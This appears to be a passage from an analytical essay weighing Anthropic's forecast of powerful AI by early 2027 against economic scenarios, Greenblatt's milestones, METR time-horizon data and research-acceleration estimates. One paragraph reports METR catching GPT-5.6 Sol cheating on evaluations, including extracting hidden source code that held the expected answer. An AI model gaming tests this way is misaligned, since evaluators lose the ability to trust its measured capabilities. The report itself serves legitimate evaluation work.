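In the same conversation with Cowen, Clark forecast growth of 3 to 5 percent a year, which seems to fit badly with powerful AI by 2027. Cowen had asked for his best estimate of US growth ten years out, so the forecast is for about 2035, eight years after powerful AI would have arrived. When they spoke, growth was about 2.2 percent. Cowen expected AI to add only half a percentage point a year and called predictions of 20 or 30 percent absurd.

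Clark's explanation was that AI would create a small but very fast-growing part of the economy, while large sectors such as health care would adopt it slowly. He also thought AI researchers habitually underestimate how hard the physical world is to deal with. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which showed great promise but then took years of hard work to spread. He also said he would not let a robot hold his baby if it performed like the robot hands in a paper he had just read, which succeeded only 60 percent of the time.

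The figures are consistent for the first few years. If AI-driven industries make up 5 percent of the economy and grow by 30 percent a year while everything else grows by 2 percent, the whole economy grows by 3.4 percent at first, which is within Clark's range. But if those rates lasted for ten years, the AI-driven industries would make up 37 percent of the economy, and the whole economy would be growing by more than 12 percent a year.

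For growth to be only 3 to 5 percent in 2035, as Clark predicts, something must still be holding the economy back. Falling prices could do this, because when a kind of work becomes very cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it even as they use more of it, and slower sectors then limit overall growth. That is plausible for a while, especially in construction and health care, but harder to believe after eight years in which millions of Nobel-level AI engineers could have been working on better robot hands. Clark said that rapid growth in automated factories would prove him wrong, and admitted that he had consistently underestimated AI progress. So his explanation reconciles powerful AI in 2027 with ordinary growth in 2028, but is much less convincing for 2035, the year Cowen asked about.

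### The $44 trillion scenario

By October 2026, Clark was quoting much larger numbers. At the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok, he said an internal Anthropic model projected US output of $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion at the time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). He granted that this "sounds very outlandish" but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve.

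The figure matches the most extreme of three scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a project that Clark helped start and direct. Korinek and colleagues built the model it uses.

| Scenario for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| US GDP, in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
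| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The $44 trillion is adjusted for inflation. It is nearly 50 percent more than the 2024 figure of $30 trillion, and 40 percent more than the figure for mid-2026. The scenario ends at the start of 2030, so the economy would have to grow by an average of about 10 percent a year for the three and a half years from mid-2026. That is at least twice the rate Clark had expected for 2035, and it would come years earlier.

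Clark's two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because he gave Cowen a best estimate, while in Bangkok he was describing a conditional scenario. In the extreme case, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects, does 90 percent of that work without a person, and creates no new tasks for people. Anthropic thinks this would probably require AI that improves itself. Korinek and colleagues state that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. Peter McCrory, who helped build the model, told Axios that the scenarios were "not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). An audience that heard only the $44 trillion figure could easily have taken it for Anthropic's forecast.

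Data on Claude use help set the starting point for all three scenarios, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. The scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027, so the Index cannot yet show which path the economy is on. Outside economists who reviewed the model disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some thought the extreme case was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated what was already visible. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

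The model also reaches 15 percent growth without a rapid advance in robotics. In 2025, Clark had treated slow progress in robotics as the main thing that could prove him wrong. The model can reach that growth because the jobs open to AI, in management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of US workers. The physical world still matters, since the extreme scenario needs 56 percent more capital, much of it computing equipment, than the economy would otherwise have in 2030. When Korinek and colleagues made the supply of capital much less responsive to demand, GDP ended up 21 percent above the path without AI, instead of 32 percent.

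## How the forecast has fared against outside tests and events

Anthropic never said what would count as the forecast failing. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research supplied a test by asking what a country of geniuses in a datacenter would be able to do. He inferred three abilities:

- It could carry out AI research with virtually no human help, about as fast as people would have done it or faster.
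- It could do nearly all the remote scientific work of most individual companies or laboratories, in most fields, once it had the background information.
- It could do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take on perhaps a quarter of such work in the US.

Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly wrong if AI plainly could do none of these by the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous, since it counts the first half of the year as "early 2027". He expected the first ability to be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent, although he thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years.

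### What 2026 should have looked like

Waiting until mid-2027 to judge the forecast would leave no time to prepare, so Greenblatt worked out what should happen in 2026 if it was right. He started from AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI speeds up its own development. He reads the scenario as reaching powerful AI in September 2027. He moved that date to March 2027, adjusted for real progress being about four months behind the scenario, and shortened the remaining steps to 60 percent of their original time.

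| Date | Milestone if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
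| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |

Greenblatt set the milestones himself. Anthropic had offered few, apart from Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt judged that this prediction had not come true.

His main reason for doubt was a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. As of November, he expected the trend to reach about 16 hours at 50 percent success and 3 hours at 80 percent by the end of 2026.

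Work inside AI companies is messier than benchmark tasks, and Greenblatt guessed that horizons there were half as long. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then equal one working day at an AI company, so he expected AI to reach the March milestone around December 2026. Going from one-day tasks in March to two-week tasks in June would require horizons to double roughly every four weeks.

Greenblatt was most sympathetic to an objection to the trend itself. The argument was that in eighteen months AI had gone from barely being able to do software engineering on its own to being decent at many kinds of it. Another eighteen months of similar progress might automate the whole job, especially if companies began training directly for long tasks. He agreed that the trend had not been used for prediction long enough to deserve much trust. But he thought going from automated engineering to powerful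 AI might take another one to four years, so even if engineering were fully automated by December 2026, the forecast would probably not come true.

Another objection was that AI would speed up AI research and push progress above the trend. Greenblatt replied that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70 percent faster. Others expected horizons to start growing faster than exponentially, but for the forecast to hold, nearly all of that change would have had to happen within the next two doublings. A breakthrough could also have made the forecast come true, though Greenblatt thought breakthroughs big enough to break the trend came about once a decade.

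### Longer tasks, and trouble measuring them

Time horizons grew faster in 2026 than Greenblatt had extrapolated. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that they would reach 24 hours by December. Less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra called that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

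By June the measurement was no longer reliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated on the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

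On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated results, which include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

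A working week is about 40 hours, two and a half times what Greenblatt had extrapolated for the end of the year. Halving that, as he suggested, gives two and a half days of work inside an AI company. His milestones called for AI to reach that level by about April. On this measure, progress has been faster than he expected but is still about seven months behind the schedule for powerful AI in March 2027.

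OpenAI's own figures are lower. Its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. One of Greenblatt's examples for June 2026 was that AI would usually manage to write a production-ready inference system for an unfamiliar chip.

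Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to argue that the famous charts are misleading. He calculated that extrapolating METR's trend to September gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, since Naam estimated the longer horizon from a general index of AI capability, and some tasks that researchers give to agents may be impossible. But Greenblatt's milestones were about work inside AI companies, so the internal figures are closer to what he meant, and they fall short even of the day-long tasks he himself expected.

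### The speed of research at Anthropic

The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. In early November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The update found this acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which Greenblatt had thought was running ahead of reality.

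Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much research labor must speed up for the pace of capabilities progress to double. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and computing power, so if only the algorithms are speeding up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra put the required labor speedup at about ten times.

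Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve times. Greenblatt's milestone for September was five, though he was counting only research engineering.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The published measurement uses an internal version of an AI capability index. People are also poor judges of their own speed. A commenter on wunan's LessWrong page who doubted an earlier Anthropic figure cited a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

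The acceleration could be real even if agents' time horizons are fairly short. A researcher who supervises dozens of agents on tasks of a few hours each could get far more done, even though no agent could run a project for months. Automating the research without a human supervisor is much harder, and METR (2026) concluded from its September tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

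Lifland and colleagues now expect that an AI company could do without human researchers sometime in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Greenblatt still places that milestone before powerful AI. He had said in advance that he would raise his estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 from 6 percent to about 15 percent if AI reached the June milestones on time, but it did not.

### Clark's new forecast

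In May 2026, in *Automating AI Research*, Clark forecast when a frontier model could train its own successor without human involvement, a narrower milestone than powerful AI. He did not expect it in 2026, but gave it a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027 and about 60 percent by the end of 2028. He thought a smaller model, well behind the frontier, might train its own successor within a year or two.

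Clark built his case from many benchmarks, none of which he considered decisive alone. One tests whether AI can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. In another, Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the training four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI did worse at fine-tuning small models for other tasks, scoring 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for versions made by human experts.

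Clark cited METR's figure of 12 hours and Cotra's view that 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable. He argued that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, in which people make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. He thought AI could do a lot of that work without brilliant ideas.

Clark did not expect automation sooner because AI had not yet shown enough creativity. The field occasionally needs an idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and AI had not yet produced one. He did see early hints of creativity in mathematics. When mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, it solved 13, and they found one of the solutions interesting. Clark thought that if AI could not train its successor by the end of 2028, the current approach probably had a fundamental flaw.

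Clark did not say what this meant for powerful AI. On Greenblatt's reading, powerful AI must be able to automate AI research, so its probability by early 2027 has to be below the 30 percent Clark gave for the whole year. If the 30 percent were spread evenly over 2027, the probability by Greenblatt's July deadline would be 15 percent, which would mean that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thought the company's own forecast was unlikely to come true.

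But Clark never accepted that reading, and none of the four properties in Anthropic's definition mentions AI research. A system might in principle match Nobel Prize winners and still need people to help build its successor. This is a weak defense of the forecast, because the creativity Clark found missing is much of what wins Nobel Prizes.

### "The singularity is here"

Clark sounded much bolder in Bangkok on October 17, in the lecture where he quoted the $44 trillion scenario. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, told the audience that "the singularity is here", meaning the point at which AI speeds up science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up. He thought 2026 had brought convincing evidence of it. AI had supplied core insights for longstanding math problems, researchers had used it to design viruses from scratch, and it was increasingly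 able to run lab equipment remotely. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

The claim that a singularity is in its early stages differs from the one Clark made to Congress. Such a singularity could lead to powerful AI in a few months or in several years, and Clark spoke only of faster progress "in the coming years". His examples show that AI can now contribute at the frontier of some sciences, but not that science as a whole has sped up. The writer Vernor Vinge, whom Clark quoted, also set a stricter standard in 1993, when he described progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence.

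### The four properties in December 2026

The first property is intellect at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and the forecast looks good in mathematics. Clark told the IMF audience that people had used AI to propose solutions to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several open Erdős problems. That goes well beyond the 13 solutions he treated in May as a hint of creativity. But he also warned then that mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to invention by AI, so success there may not carry over to other fields.

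AI does worse on tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training methods help explain the gap. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Nobel Prizes often reward such choices, so the forecast's claim about "most disciplines" remains unproven.

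AI systems have become much more autonomous. METR's latest result comes close to Anthropic's example of a week of unsupervised programming, but only with a 50% chance of success. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work, set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for employees.

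The forecast about interfaces is harder to judge, because METR measures time horizons on software tasks, which are weak evidence of how well AI handles video, audio or a mouse. Reliability matters too, since a laboratory that lets AI order supplies needs every order to be right. Under Greenblatt's milestones, AI would be extremely reliable by June 2026 on small, self-contained jobs of about half an hour inside AI companies. OpenAI's time horizon of 12 minutes at 80 percent success suggests that AI was still well short of that in the autumn.

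Judging by Clark's laboratory examples, AI can act on the physical world in some of the ways Anthropic described. Robots seem further behind. Clark told the IMF audience that AI would change robotics as it had changed coding, and that the change had already begun.

None of this settles the forecast yet, because early 2027 has not begun and Greenblatt's deadline is almost seven months away. A deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues excluded from their own forecast, would make it harder to judge whether Clark was right. If Anthropic held back a model and the forecast missed by a few weeks, the company could fairly blame the delay. The delay would be a poor excuse for a longer miss, because Clark forecast that someone would build powerful AI, and a delay at Anthropic would not by itself stop OpenAI or Google.
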